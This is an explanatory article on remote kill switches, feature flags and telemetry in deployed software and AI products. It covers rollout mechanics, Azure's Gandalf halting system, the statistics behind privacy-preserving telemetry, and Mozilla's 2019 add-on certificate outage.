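# Remote kill switches and feature flags in deployed AI systems: how they work, why they rely on telemetry, and what that costs in privacy

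## How a vendor switches off software it has already shipped

Software vendors keep control over many products after customers have started using them. A browser maker can turn off a feature in copies already running on people's laptops, and an AI company can withdraw a model from its chatbot between one message and the next. In an emergency, a vendor can use a kill switch to turn off a feature, a model, an account or a whole product without a new release. Most kill switches are feature flags used for this purpose. A feature flag is a named setting that a program reads while it runs, and its value determines whether a piece of code runs and for whom.

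Vendors use kill switches and feature flags to stop faulty releases, meet legal orders and enforce their terms. Using them well requires someone to notice a problem, work out which users it affects, and check that the switch worked. Much of the information for this comes from telemetry, the data that a running product sends back to its vendor about errors, speed and use. Telemetry can also reveal a good deal about the people using the product, so designing a kill switch involves decisions about their privacy.

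### A flag in a few lines of code

At its simplest, a flag is an if-statement. Suppose an AI assistant app lets people attach files to their messages, and its developers want to be able to turn attachments off:

```python
if flags.get("file-attachments", user=user_id, default=True):
    show_attach_button()
else:
    hide_attach_button()
```

*Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) distinguishes the "toggle point", where the code branches, from the "toggle router", which selects the branch. The router can read the flag's setting from the source code, a local file, or a remote server. The vendor has remote control only if the setting comes from the vendor's server. Both branches must already be in the shipped program, so a flag can switch between them but can't deliver a repair.

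Feature flags are an old technique, but their use in rapid software release is fairly recent. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams, 2019) traces that use to the photo-sharing site Flickr in 2009. In the paper's survey of practitioners from 38 companies a decade later, every respondent used a dedicated tool to create and manage flags.

### One change, step by step

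Suppose attachments begin to crash the app on older Android phones. A code fix would have to go through the app store, and many people would install it late or never. *MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), which describes the system that controls Meta's phone apps, reports that a tenth of the installations of Meta's largest Android app came from releases more than 217 days old. So an engineer opens a web page and changes the flag instead.

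The change goes first into the flag store, a database that holds every flag, its possible values and the rules for choosing between them. The engineer could set the flag to false for everyone, or write a targeting rule that makes it false only on Android 9 and below. Rules can also switch a feature on for a percentage of users. To reach about 5%, for example, the software turns each user's identifier into a number from 0 to 99 and switches the feature on for numbers below 5. The same identifier always gives the same number, so the feature doesn't switch on and off for any one person.

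The setting then has to reach the phones, by a route called the control channel. LaunchDarkly, a company that sells flag-management software, sends changes through a content delivery network, a set of servers spread around the world. An app can receive these changes by streaming, which keeps a connection open and delivers them almost at once, or by polling, which checks for them at fixed intervals. Polling is slower but uses less battery and data. On most phones, LaunchDarkly's software streams while the app is on the screen and polls once an hour while the app is in the background. On iPhones, it doesn't fetch settings in the background.

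The app stores the settings in a local cache, so it can read a flag without a network request. If the connection drops, the app keeps using the last values it received, even if the vendor has since changed them.

A program may also receive a new setting well before applying it. Chrome, Google's browser, fetches its settings file every 30 minutes, but according to Google's *Understand Chrome Variations*, the new values take effect only when the user restarts the browser. Once Meta's apps have read a value, they keep it for the rest of the session, because a button that changes color while someone is using it looks like a bug.

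If a program has never fetched a value, it uses the built-in default (`default=True` in the code above). *Kill Switches*, a guide from the monitoring software company Datadog, recommends a default of true so that a network problem doesn't turn off a working feature. But with that default, a machine that cannot fetch settings will keep running the feature after the vendor has switched it off.

For risky features, Google prefers the opposite arrangement, in which Chrome ships with the feature switched off and Google turns it on remotely. Google's *What is a Chrome Finch experiment?* (2025) explains that Finch, the internal name for Chrome's remote settings, never reaches every user, partly because some companies forbid it on their machines. If a faulty feature shipped switched on, Google could not use Finch to turn it off for those users, so shipping it off protects them. It gives less protection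 to a machine that received the "on" setting and then lost contact, because the old value is still in its cache.

Neither default prevents a failure that Uber, the ride-hailing company, describes. An app has stored a flag as "on" and reads it at launch, before the newest settings arrive. If the code behind the flag crashes the app, it will crash at every launch before the app can receive the instruction to turn the flag off. Uber's remedy is a silent push notification, which overwrites the stored value without the user seeing anything.

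### Kinds of flag, and which of them is a kill switch

Hodgson divides flags by purpose, and the different kinds last for very different lengths of time. Release flags hide unfinished work inside a shipped program, and developers should generally remove them within a week or two. Experiment flags show different versions to different groups of users and last for the hours or weeks it takes to get a statistically meaningful result. Permission flags limit some features to certain customers, such as those on a paid plan, and can stay for years.

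Operations flags let the people who run a system turn parts of it off when something goes wrong. According to Hodgson, most are temporary, because a team can remove the flag once it trusts the new feature. The few that stay in place almost indefinitely are the kill switches. Hodgson gives the example of a shop that turns off its recommendations panel when traffic is heavy, to keep the checkout working. In its guide, Datadog tells customers to mark a kill switch as permanent, which stops the cleanup tools from listing it as stale.

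A kill switch can therefore turn off as little as one panel on one page. Others have a wider scope, such as one customer's account or a model that millions of people use.

Long-lived switches cause problems because the software around them changes. Meta's apps once had a safeguard that treated an unusually large number of emergency settings on a phone as a sign of damaged storage and reset every setting to its built-in default. This worked for years, but Guo and colleagues recount that in 2021 Meta ran a drill that switched off many features at once to practice for a capacity shortage. The number of emergency settings passed the safeguard's threshold, and many phones reset all their settings.

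### Staged rollout and rollback

Flags also let a vendor release a change gradually, so that a fault affects fewer people before the vendor turns the change off. In a staged rollout, the vendor gives the change to a small share of users, compares them with everyone else, and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. Developers often call the small group the canary group.

Meta's experience suggests that testing a change on a very small group of users misses many faults. Its system tries each change of settings on 0.5 percent of users for 30 minutes, then on half of all users for four hours. In one month it ran 81,014 of these tests and caught 15 bugs, all in the second stage. In one case, the bad setting applied only to a small group of Android users, so the first stage included hardly any of them, and the second stage recorded about 3,000 crashes. Catching a bug in the second stage means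 that up to half of all users can encounter it first.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version or setting after a change proves faulty. Rolling back with a flag works only if the old code is still installed. Microsoft does this on a large scale in Windows, through a system called Known Issue Rollback. Most code changes in its monthly updates carry a flag that can return the computer to the previous behavior. This lets Microsoft undo one change and keep the rest of the update, where users once had to uninstall the whole thing. Microsoft leaves security fixes out of the system.

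### Where the switch sits

How reliable a switch is depends largely on whose computer it runs on. A server-side switch runs on the vendor's machines, so it works whatever the user has installed. If the switch is client-side, meaning it is part of the software on the user's machine, it works only if that machine receives the new setting and applies it.

A client-side switch in Windows takes effect only under certain conditions. Home computers download a rollback within 24 hours and may then need a restart. A computer that never connects to Microsoft's update service doesn't receive it. For computers that a company manages, Microsoft publishes a policy file that the company's administrator has to apply, so the customer decides whether to use it.

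A hosted chatbot is one of the easier AI products for a vendor to change, because the model and its instructions are on the vendor's servers and a change there applies from the next message. Existing flag software can make these changes. LaunchDarkly's tools for AI applications return a model's name and the text of its prompts where an ordinary flag would return true or false, so a vendor can move every user off a faulty model with the same kind of edit it would use to hide a button.

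An installed AI agent, a program that reads files and runs commands on the user's computer, usually has both kinds of switch. The vendor can refuse requests to the model on its servers, which stops an agent that depends on that model. Features of the local program depend on client-side flags, and the user may be able to stop the program from fetching them. Anthropic's *Environment variables*, a reference page for its coding agent Claude Code, describes settings that do this and the features that stop working as a result.

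A vendor can still control a model stored on a user's computer if the model runs inside a program that the vendor manages. Chrome, for example, can download Gemini Nano, a small Google language model that runs on the user's own computer. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser checks for new versions at startup and switches to them without a pause. It also deletes the model when disk space runs low or when a company's policy disables the feature, even while the model is answering a prompt. But if someone copies an openly released model and runs it with independent software, the developer cannot recall the copy.

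### Instructions down, reports up

The control channel carries settings from the vendor to the product, and telemetry carries reports from the product to the vendor. A switch can work with very little telemetry, though people tend to confuse control with telemetry, partly because products combine them.

Chrome sends Google little data when it fetches its settings file. The request includes the browser's version number and the device's operating system. Chrome then uses a random number stored on the device to place itself in a test group, so Google's server doesn't need to choose a group for each person. Chrome sends usage statistics only if a separate setting is on. Like any internet request, the request for the settings file also exposes the sender's network address.

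A vendor can still switch off a feature without telemetry, but it has less information for deciding when to do so and may have to wait for complaints. It also knows less about which users are affected. If crash reports show that attachments fail only on old Android phones, the vendor can turn them off only on those phones. Without the reports, the cautious choice is to turn them off for all users. The vendor also has trouble confirming afterwards that the switch worked. Microsoft collects data about rollbacks for this purpose, and Meta's apps periodically send copies of their settings for comparison with the server's.

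Many products combine feature flags with telemetry, partly because targeting often needs an identifier. A rule that covers 5 percent of users has to select the same people every time, and OpenFeature, an open standard for flag software, warns that some systems may behave unpredictably if the program supplies no identifying key. Experiments also need a record of who saw which version. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for feature flags in events*, part of a widely used standard for monitoring data, recommends including a unique identifier whenever software logs the result of a flag. The same software kit often handles both flags and telemetry. LaunchDarkly's kits send reports every few seconds from servers and about every 30 seconds from phones. Customers can turn this off, but LaunchDarkly strongly advises against doing so outside testing because many features depend on the reports, including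 staged releases monitored for faults.

Identifiers can also make an emergency fix faster. Uber keeps a table of which flags are on for each user and device, so in an emergency it sends its silent notification only to the people affected. It sends about 3,000 notifications a second, so reaching 100,000 affected users takes a little over half a minute. Reaching ten million users, most of them unaffected, would take about 56 minutes.

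Targeting doesn't have to send personal details to the vendor, because software can compare a user's details with a rule's conditions either on the vendor's servers or on the user's device. LaunchDarkly's client-side kits send the details to the company's servers, which apply the rules and return only the answer. A developer can mark an email address as private, which stops LaunchDarkly from storing it, but the kit still sends it for the comparison, and the key that identifies the user can never be private. The key can be a random string, which hides the person's name but still links one visit to the next. *SDK installation*, from the competing vendor CloudBees, describes a system in which the device receives the rules and compares them with details it already has, and never sends those details back.

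LaunchDarkly has a good reason for its choice, since rules can contain customers' names or other identifiers, and anyone can take apart an app on their own phone and read them. Evaluating rules on the device keeps the user's personal details from the vendor, but it can expose the rules. Many emergency rules could mention only a version number and an operating system, which reveal little, so there is little reason to send personal details off the device to evaluate them.

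### How long it takes to turn something off

The time to disable a faulty feature is the sum of three delays:

time to disable = detection + decision + delivery

The detection stage lasts from the start of the fault until someone notices it. The decision stage then lasts until someone activates the kill switch, and the delivery stage lasts from that point until the user's program applies the new setting.

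In a hypothetical app, each copy checks for new settings every 60 minutes, with the copies' checks spread evenly over the hour. A fault begins at 9:00, the vendor notices it at 9:40, and an engineer switches the feature off at 10:00. One-sixtieth of the connected copies then fetch the new setting each minute, so half are still running the faulty feature at 10:30, and the last one stops at 11:00. Connected copies run the faulty feature for an average of 90 minutes: 40 until the vendor notices, 20 more until the engineer acts, and an average of 30 until the next check. Offline copies run it until they reconnect.

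If the app polled every ten minutes, the average delivery delay would fall from 30 minutes to 5, and the total delay from 90 to 65. Even instant delivery would leave a delay of an hour. Once the app polls often enough, a vendor gains more by noticing faults sooner than by speeding up delivery, which is the practical argument for telemetry.

Stopping a faulty system sometimes takes longer than detecting the fault. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost nearly $400 million after it accidentally reused an old flag and activated code that had been dormant for eight years. According to Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues, its developers realized within two minutes that the system was misbehaving but took 45 minutes to stop it. Better monitoring could therefore have saved two minutes at most.

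Delivery to phones can also be much slower than the arithmetic suggests. Meta's apps check for new settings when someone opens them, but only if at least four hours have passed since the last check. When Guo and colleagues changed a test setting, only 26 percent of reads returned the new value after four hours, and 85 percent after a day. This was a hard case because the app read the setting as soon as it started, before a new value could arrive. Typically, about 99.7 percent of the values the app reads match the server's. But a vendor would want to switch off faulty startup code quickly.

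In 2016, a Meta developer mistakenly changed the maximum number of comments an app would fetch from 25 to 0, and comments vanished. Meta quickly corrected the number on its servers, but most phones took more than a day to pick it up. The company then built an emergency push, which notifies phones that an urgent setting is waiting. In the later test, the push alone raised coverage after four hours only from 26 to 40 percent, because the apps still had to restart before they used the new value. Meta can also force the restart, even while someone is using the app, and it does so in almost all of its real emergencies, which happen about once a quarter. The researchers estimated that a forced restart brings coverage close to 100 percent, based on the design and on tests on their own devices, because they weren't willing to restart the app on real users' phones for an experiment.

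## Microsoft Azure: how much data an automatic halt needs

By the late 2010s, Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, was releasing more than 300 updates a day, far too many for engineers to watch one by one. So Microsoft automated much of the detection and decision stages with a program called Gandalf, which monitored telemetry from across the cloud, identified the update causing problems and stopped it. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) described how the program worked after 18 months of use, and Microsoft was still presenting it as Azure's global watchdog in 2021.

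Azure already released its updates in stages, but the older monitoring tools each monitored a single component, so they could miss an update to one service that broke another. Release managers spent a lot of time emailing other teams to find out whether an alarm was real.

### How Gandalf found the bad update

Gandalf took in more than 20 terabytes of data a day. This included performance data, such as memory use, and records of faults, such as operating system crashes, reboots and failed requests. Gandalf also received a record of every update, showing which version went onto which machine and when.

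The program first sorted error messages into types, because one error code can cover several problems. It then used the previous 30 days of data to forecast how often each type should occur each hour, and flagged any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. A fixed limit would have worked badly, because customers create more virtual machines on weekdays and so run into more errors then.

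The harder problem was deciding which update to blame, since about 45 percent of Azure's clusters (groups of machines) received more than one update in a day. Gandalf treated each fault as a vote against every update installed on that machine before the fault occurred. A fault that occurred before an update counted as a veto, which was evidence that the update was innocent. The program combined the two in a score:

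score = Σ wᵢ × log[(Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1)]

B is the number of vetoes from the 72 hours before the update. Pᵢ is the number of votes within one of four periods after the update: one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours, or the whole time since. The weights wᵢ for these periods are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so a fault soon after an update counts most.

Suppose a fault occurred 5 times in the three days before an update and 40 times in the hour after it. The fraction for that hour is 36/6, or 6, and its logarithm is positive. If the fault had occurred 35 times before the update, the fraction would be 6/36 and its logarithm would be negative, which suggests that the update did not cause the fault.

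Gandalf also checked where the faults were. It ruled out any update that had reached fewer than 80 percent of the machines with the fault, then attributed the fault to the remaining update with the highest score. Li and colleagues report that this location check raised precision, the share of alarms that were genuine, by 77 percent.

Finally, a classifier trained on past rollouts used measures such as the number of machines and customers affected to determine whether the damage was serious enough to stop the update. If it was, the deployment software halted the rollout and the responsible team received a ticket with the evidence.

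Gandalf ran a fast and a slow version of this analysis. The fast version looked at the hour before and after each update and could reach a decision in about five minutes. The slow version covered 30 days of data and took about three hours. It caught problems such as a network update that crashed machines one to three days after installation.

### How well it worked

Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that host customers' software, with a precision of 92.4 percent. Li and colleagues report 100 percent recall (the share of bad updates it caught), by which they mean that no bad update went on to cause a high-impact incident.

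For the services that manage those machines, the paper reports 94.9 percent precision and 99.8 percent recall. The recall figure looks too high. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, of which 37 were genuine, and missed two bad updates, one of them because the logs were incomplete. Recall is usually the share of bad updates caught, which here is 37 of 39, or 94.9 percent. The published figure seems instead to be the share of approved updates that turned out to be sound.

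People could also overrule Gandalf. When it halted one update in an early test region, the team responsible for the update decided from experience that the errors were unrelated and had the halt lifted. Gandalf halted the update again at the next stage, and this time the team investigated and found that the update had caused the errors.

### Automatic halts in 2025 and 2026

Meta now automatically checks every code and configuration change to its production systems. Its Service Health Checker compares machines that have received a change with similar machines that haven't, whereas Gandalf had to identify afterwards which of many updates had caused a problem. If the changed machines do worse, most of Meta's release systems return them to the previous version.

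False alarms were the main difficulty at Meta, according to *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026). Engineers learn to ignore a check that often fires for no reason, and each false alarm delays the releases waiting in the queue. Meta let engineers test a revised check on 30 days of past data before using it, and improved the default checks, which most teams never change. Within a year, the false-positive rate fell from 12.1 to 2.7 percent.

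A health check can also run too early to catch a fault. On October 29, 2025, a faulty configuration took down Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to customers' websites, for nearly nine hours (InfoQ, 2025). Microsoft had released the configuration in stages, and it had passed a health check at each one. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that the crash came from a cleanup task that ran after the checks. By then the configuration had spread worldwide and replaced the "last known good" copy that Microsoft kept for rollbacks. Collecting more data during the checks wouldn't have helped, because the servers were still healthy then.

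Microsoft has since made the servers finish processing a configuration before the rollout moves on, so a fault of this kind should show up within ten seconds. It also lengthened the rollout from 5–10 minutes to about 45 minutes. Another safeguard, the "Food Taster", is a separate process on each server that loads a new configuration first and handles no customer traffic. Microsoft expected to have it in place worldwide in January 2026.

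Restarting a paused rollout also needs care. A later incident review in Microsoft's *Azure status history* lists a repair, due in October 2026, to stop paused operating system updates from resuming on many network gateways at once.

Some companies try to predict which changes will fail before anyone installs them. This needs no new reports from users, but it misses many failures. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) found that holding back the riskiest 5 percent of changes at Meta would catch 18.7 percent of serious incidents, and that catching 84.6 percent would require holding back half of all changes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a newer model at Amazon's Prime Video that identified 78.8 percent of risky changes in a test on data from 2024. It missed about a fifth of them, so vendors also need to monitor changes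 after release.

### How many users it takes to see a fault

Gandalf monitored computers that Microsoft runs, so Microsoft didn't need each customer's consent to collect reports. A vendor whose software runs on people's own phones or laptops often needs their consent, and the number of people who send reports determines how small a fault the vendor can detect.

Suppose an app crashes for 0.1 percent of users each day and a faulty update doubles that to 0.2 percent. The vendor gives the update to one randomly chosen group and leaves another on the old version. The number of reporting users needed in each group is roughly:

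n ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The old crash rate is p₀ and the new one is p₁. The number 7.85 comes from two choices about errors. If the update is harmless, the test should raise a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time, counting apparent improvements as well as apparent harm. If the crash rate really has doubled, the test should detect it 80 percent of the time. With these rates:

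n ≈ 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

In groups of that size, about 24 people would crash on the old version and 47 on the new one. Meta's first test group is 0.5 percent of users, so it would be that large only in an app with at least 4.7 million users. Severe faults are much easier to spot. If the update raised the crash rate to 5 percent, about 160 users in each group would be enough.

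Faults that affect only some devices are harder to detect. If the crash rate doubles on one-tenth of phones and stays the same on the rest, the overall rate rises only from 0.1 to 0.11 percent, and detecting that takes about 1.65 million users in each group. If reports include the phone model, the vendor can examine the affected phones separately and needs only 23,500 of them in each group. That requires about 235,000 users in each group overall, one-seventh as many.

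The formula also assumes that the vendor checks the results only once. A monitoring system checks them repeatedly, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5 percent to about 19 percent. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) presents a test that allows for continuous checking. In a real software release where half the devices received the new version, the test detected an increase in out-of-memory crashes almost immediately. Such tests usually need a larger sample than the formula gives.

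All of this depends on having something to count. A chatbot that starts giving worse answers may produce no errors at all.

### What opt-outs hide

If a random 30 percent of users turn telemetry off, the vendor can still get the same number of reports by enlarging each group to 23,500 / 0.7, or about 33,600 users. For a product with millions of users, that's a modest increase.

Opt-outs do more harm when the people who choose them differ from everyone else. Suppose a fault affects only people who have turned telemetry off, perhaps because it involves a privacy setting they tend to use. Their crash rate could rise from 0.1 to 0.43 percent. That would double the rate across all users, but the rate among people who report would stay at 0.1 percent. Adding users wouldn't reveal the fault, because none of the people it affects send reports.

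Some evidence suggests that people who refuse to share data differ from those who agree. *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024) analyzed 13,154 people whom researchers had asked about joining a study that involved logging in to their Amazon accounts. About 10 percent declined, and older people were significantly more likely to do so. Sharing a shopping history is a much bigger request than sharing crash counts, so the pattern may not hold for telemetry. But if it does, and older people also keep their phones longer, faults on old phones would be underreported.

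Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but the comparison still covers only the people who report. A vendor can get some evidence from its own servers, such as a sudden drop in requests from a particular version. Meta's health checks can include a rule for missing data, because a crashed machine may send nothing. For a fault that appears only on the user's device, the vendor may have to rely on complaints.

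### Adding noise to each report

A vendor can also try to make reporting less intrusive, so that it has less need to identify the people behind the data. One method is local differential privacy, in which each device adds random noise to its answer before sending it. In the simplest form, randomized response, the vendor asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the app crashed today, and the device is programmed to sometimes send the wrong answer.

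A number called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether it crashed, the device answers truthfully with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1). When ε is 1, it answers truthfully about 73 percent of the time and gives the opposite answer the other 27 percent. A "yes" is then only about 2.7 times as likely from a device that crashed as from one that didn't, so a single report is weak evidence of whether its sender crashed.

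The vendor can still estimate the overall crash rate, because it knows how often devices give false answers:

share answering "yes" = 0.269 + 0.462 × true crash rate

When the true rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the share of users answering "yes" rises only from 26.94 to 26.99 percent. The vendor needs about 14.5 million users in each group to detect such a small change among so many false answers. That is around 600 times as many as before, and very few products have that many users to test on.

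Choosing a larger ε reduces the number of users but also weakens the protection:

| ε | Chance of a truthful answer | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 23,500 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 28,800 |
| 1.672 | 84% | 4.5 million |
| 1 | 73% | 14.5 million |

Apple and Microsoft have used the two middle values, though for different questions. According to *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the privacy researcher who blogs as Ted, Apple applies an ε of 8 per user per day when it collects data on which websites crash its Safari browser or drain the battery. In the crash test above, an ε of 8 would make a "yes" almost 3,000 times as likely from a device that crashed as from one that didn't, which gives the user little protection. Windows uses an ε of 1.672 for each six-hour period when it measures how long people spend in particular apps. Google used local differential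 privacy in Chrome through a system called RAPPOR, which it has since retired.

*Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (2017), the paper behind the Windows system, points out that repeated reports weaken the protection. If a device's true answer stayed the same for a month and the device added fresh noise each day with an ε of 1, its most common reported answer would be the true one more than 99 percent of the time. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for AI models that run on users' devices, would track each device's total privacy loss and block any report that would push it past a set limit.

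### Adding up reports without reading them

Secure aggregation instead lets the vendor learn the total number of crashes without seeing any one device's answer. In a simple version, each device splits its answer into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each of two servers run by separate organizations.

For example, suppose all the arithmetic wraps around at 100, as on a clock with 100 hours. A device that crashed sends two numbers that add up to 1, such as 37 to the first server and 64 to the second. A device that didn't crash might send 82 and 18, which add up to 0. A third device, which also crashed, might send 5 and 96. The first server's numbers add up to 24 and the second's to 78, and together they make 2, the correct number of crashes. Neither server's numbers alone reveal which devices crashed. The two organizations running the servers could find out by pooling the numbers,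 so users have to trust them not to.

An exact total can still expose someone, particularly in a small group. If the vendor gets two totals that differ only in whether they include one person, the difference between them is that person's answer. Adding a little noise to the total prevents this, and it takes far less noise than having every device add its own. With an ε of 1, the noise typically changes the total by one or two crashes. The test would need about 24,800 users in each group, compared with 14.5 million under randomized response.

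Ted lists several products that combine this kind of aggregation with noise. The Brave browser uses it for usage statistics, and Google uses it to find new words for its Gboard phone keyboard. In Gboard, the same noise gives a weak privacy guarantee for a report seen on its own (an ε of 10) and a much stronger one once the reports are combined (0.32).

Engineers are also working on a standard protocol that different companies' software could share. Its specification, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, by Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, reached its 20th draft in October 2026, but the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, hadn't yet approved it.

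With either method, the vendor has to decide in advance what to measure. If it collects only the total number of crashes, it can't later break that number down by phone model. Its engineers also can't examine an individual failing case, which they often need to find the bug.

For example, a test of a change to a recommendation system at Meta sent wrongly formatted data to a shared service that runs AI models, and machines in that service crashed. A crash count would have pointed to the shared service, which wasn't the source of the fault. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding the cause required matching records from the test, the system that passed the data along and the model that received it. Meta's monitors can now cancel a single faulty test automatically, but only if error records identify which test sent the request.

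For an app on someone's phone, the equivalent record is a detailed crash report, which may contain file names or fragments of what the person was doing. A vendor could use secure aggregation to detect a rise in crashes, then ask only the people whose app has crashed for the full report. This would collect much less personal data, but some of those people would still have to agree to send it.

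## Firefox in 2019: an emergency fix tied to data sharing

In May 2019, some Firefox users had to turn on telemetry to get an urgent repair quickly. An expired certificate had disabled almost all of the browser's add-ons, the small programs people install to extend it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, sent the first repair through Studies, its system for running experiments. Studies worked only in browsers with telemetry turned on.

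Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*, Mozilla's incident report, estimates that 40 to 50 percent of Firefox users had add-ons. The tools they lost included password managers and content blockers, according to Neowin's *Mozilla to wipe data collected by fix*.

### How the add-ons stopped working

Firefox has required a digital signature on every add-on since 2015, because malicious add-ons had become a serious problem. The signature depends on a chain of certificates. Mozilla keeps a root certificate offline and every few years uses it to sign an intermediate certificate, which it uses to sign a separate certificate for each add-on. Firefox accepts an add-on only if it can trace a valid chain back to the root. Nearly all of the 15,000 or so add-ons shared one intermediate certificate, which expired early on May 4, Universal Time.

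Mozilla knew in advance when the intermediate certificate would expire, but the teams that produced the signatures believed Firefox ignored expiry dates. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) traces the confusion to an earlier outage, after which Mozilla had stopped Firefox from checking the dates on individual add-ons' certificates. Firefox still checked the intermediate certificate's date, and nobody had tested what would happen when it passed.

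Firefox rechecked add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, so the add-ons failed gradually. Mozilla found out when people complained on Twitter and Reddit.

### How the repair reached users

Signing every add-on again would have taken too long, and people would have had to update some of them by hand. Mozilla instead made a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one, as Eric Rescorla, Firefox's chief technology officer, explains in Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019). The existing signatures would still match the new certificate, so once it was in the browser, Firefox could complete the chain and the add-ons would work again unchanged.

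Mozilla installed the certificate remotely through Normandy, the system behind Studies. Unlike a feature flag, Normandy could deliver new code, as a special add-on with extensive access to the browser. The fix was one of these add-ons, and it installed the certificate and made Firefox recheck the add-ons it had disabled. Mozilla signed the fix with the new certificate so that Firefox would accept it while other add-ons were still failing.

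The main steps, from Rescorla's and Mooney's accounts and Mozilla's public updates, were:

| Time after Mozilla learned of the fault | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 hours | A first hotfix delayed further signature checks |
| Just under 9 hours | The new certificate went out through Studies |
| 15–21 hours | Most users had the new certificate |
| About 43 hours | Mozilla published full releases for computers and Android phones |
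| 20 days | Mozilla sent out the last follow-up fix |

The first hotfix protected people whose add-ons were still working, but it didn't restore add-ons for people who had already lost them. If the daily checks were evenly spread, about a quarter of the browsers in use had lost their add-ons by then.

Preparing the new certificate was slow partly because an engineer had to drive to the secure location where Mozilla stores the root certificate. The first few attempts were also wrong, and testing each one took an hour or two.

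Mozilla chose Studies, which used the Normandy delivery system, because it was the fastest route available. Rescorla explains in Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) that Firefox checked Normandy for changes every six hours and another delivery system, Balrog, every twelve. If checks were spread evenly, a connected user would wait an average of three hours through Normandy and six through Balrog.

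People who had turned off telemetry or Studies waited much longer, as did Android users, because Firefox for Android didn't have Studies. The first full release for them came about 35 hours after the new certificate went out. At some companies, inspection of employees' encrypted traffic also blocked the repair add-on. Users of Firefox versions packaged by Linux distributors sometimes had to wait for the distributor.

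### Turning on telemetry to get the fix

Studies was on by default. Mozilla (2019) told people who had turned it off where to find the setting and said they could disable Studies again once their add-ons were back. Some people who had opted out of telemetry opted back in only to get their add-ons working. Those who had lost a content blocker gave up some privacy to recover a tool that protects it.

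Rescorla thought it reasonable to want automatic updates without Studies, and admitted, "I had it off as well!"

Some critics objected to Mozilla's control over the browser as well as to the data it collected. One reader at OSnews compared its ability to change users' settings remotely to a backdoor. Two earlier incidents had already damaged trust in Mozilla. Shaikh recounts in *Firefox Has No Data Problem?* that Mozilla had pushed a hidden add-on to users to promote the television series *Mr. Robot*, and that Firefox had collected crash information since March 2017 even from people who had chosen not to send it. Mozilla decided to delete that crash data too.

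After the repair, Mozilla deleted the telemetry and Studies data it had collected from all users between 11:00 Universal Time on May 4 and the same time on May 11. Mozilla said in *What we do when things go wrong* (2019) that it was doing this to respect users' "potential intentions" as far as its "current set up" allowed. This suggests that it couldn't reliably tell which users had turned on telemetry only to get the repair.

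The deletion therefore also destroyed data that people had willingly shared. Mozilla lost a week of measurements from desktop users, and the repair disrupted other experiments running at the time.

### Does an emergency repair need telemetry?

Tying experiments to telemetry makes sense. Mozilla's *Data Collection*, its policy for Firefox developers, gives the example of trying a new network protocol on 1 percent of users to check that connections don't become slower or fail more often. A browser that sends no telemetry can't contribute to the result, so its user would bear the risk of an untested change for no purpose. Someone who has opted out of telemetry also probably doesn't expect to be in an experiment.

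In 2019, Mozilla knew what was wrong and wanted every affected browser to have the same certificate, so it didn't need to compare groups as it would in an experiment. Telemetry would have been more useful after the repair went out, because an urgent fix can introduce new faults. Over the following weeks, Mozilla released eight versions of the repair add-on and six full releases, partly to correct defects in earlier fixes. Some users lost data that their add-ons had stored.

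But Mozilla could have looked for such defects without requiring a report from everyone who received the repair. Firefox has millions of users, and reports from a fraction of them would have been enough. Mozilla might have missed a defect that affected only people with telemetry off, but withholding the repair from them left their add-ons broken for longer. If Mozilla only wanted to count how many browsers had installed the repair, it could do so with secure aggregation, which Firefox now supports.

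Mozilla's reviewers reached a similar conclusion. Rescorla wanted people to be able to accept updates, including hotfixes, and refuse everything else. Saint-Andre and Miller recommended separating updates from data gathering, and Mooney proposed a "big red button" for sending a hotfix to everyone. The coding agent Claude Code has a similar link, because opting out of telemetry also stops its feature flags.

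### What Firefox can change with telemetry off

Mozilla took almost seven years to separate its remote feature changes from telemetry. In the meantime, it began replacing Normandy with a newer system, Nimbus. Developers have to declare a setting before Nimbus can control it, so Lockhart, Nimbus's engineering lead, said during the transition that Normandy would remain available for urgent changes to undeclared settings.

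Nimbus runs both experiments and staged rollouts. When Firefox reads a setting that Nimbus controls, it uses the value from an experiment if there is one, otherwise the value from a rollout, and the built-in default if there is neither.

Both types of change used to depend on telemetry. In a copy of the browser's source code from November 2025, Mozilla allowed them only if three conditions held:

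```text
telemetry is on
AND studies are on
AND the administrator's policy allows studies
```

A Mozilla engineer explained the reason in *Enable Firefox Labs when Telemetry or Studies are Disabled*, an entry in Mozilla's public bug tracker. Nimbus began as a tool for experiments, so turning it off along with telemetry made sense. Once Mozilla also used it to deliver features, people who had turned telemetry off missed changes that required no measurement. If Mozilla had used a rollout to switch off a faulty feature, the instruction wouldn't have reached anyone with telemetry off.

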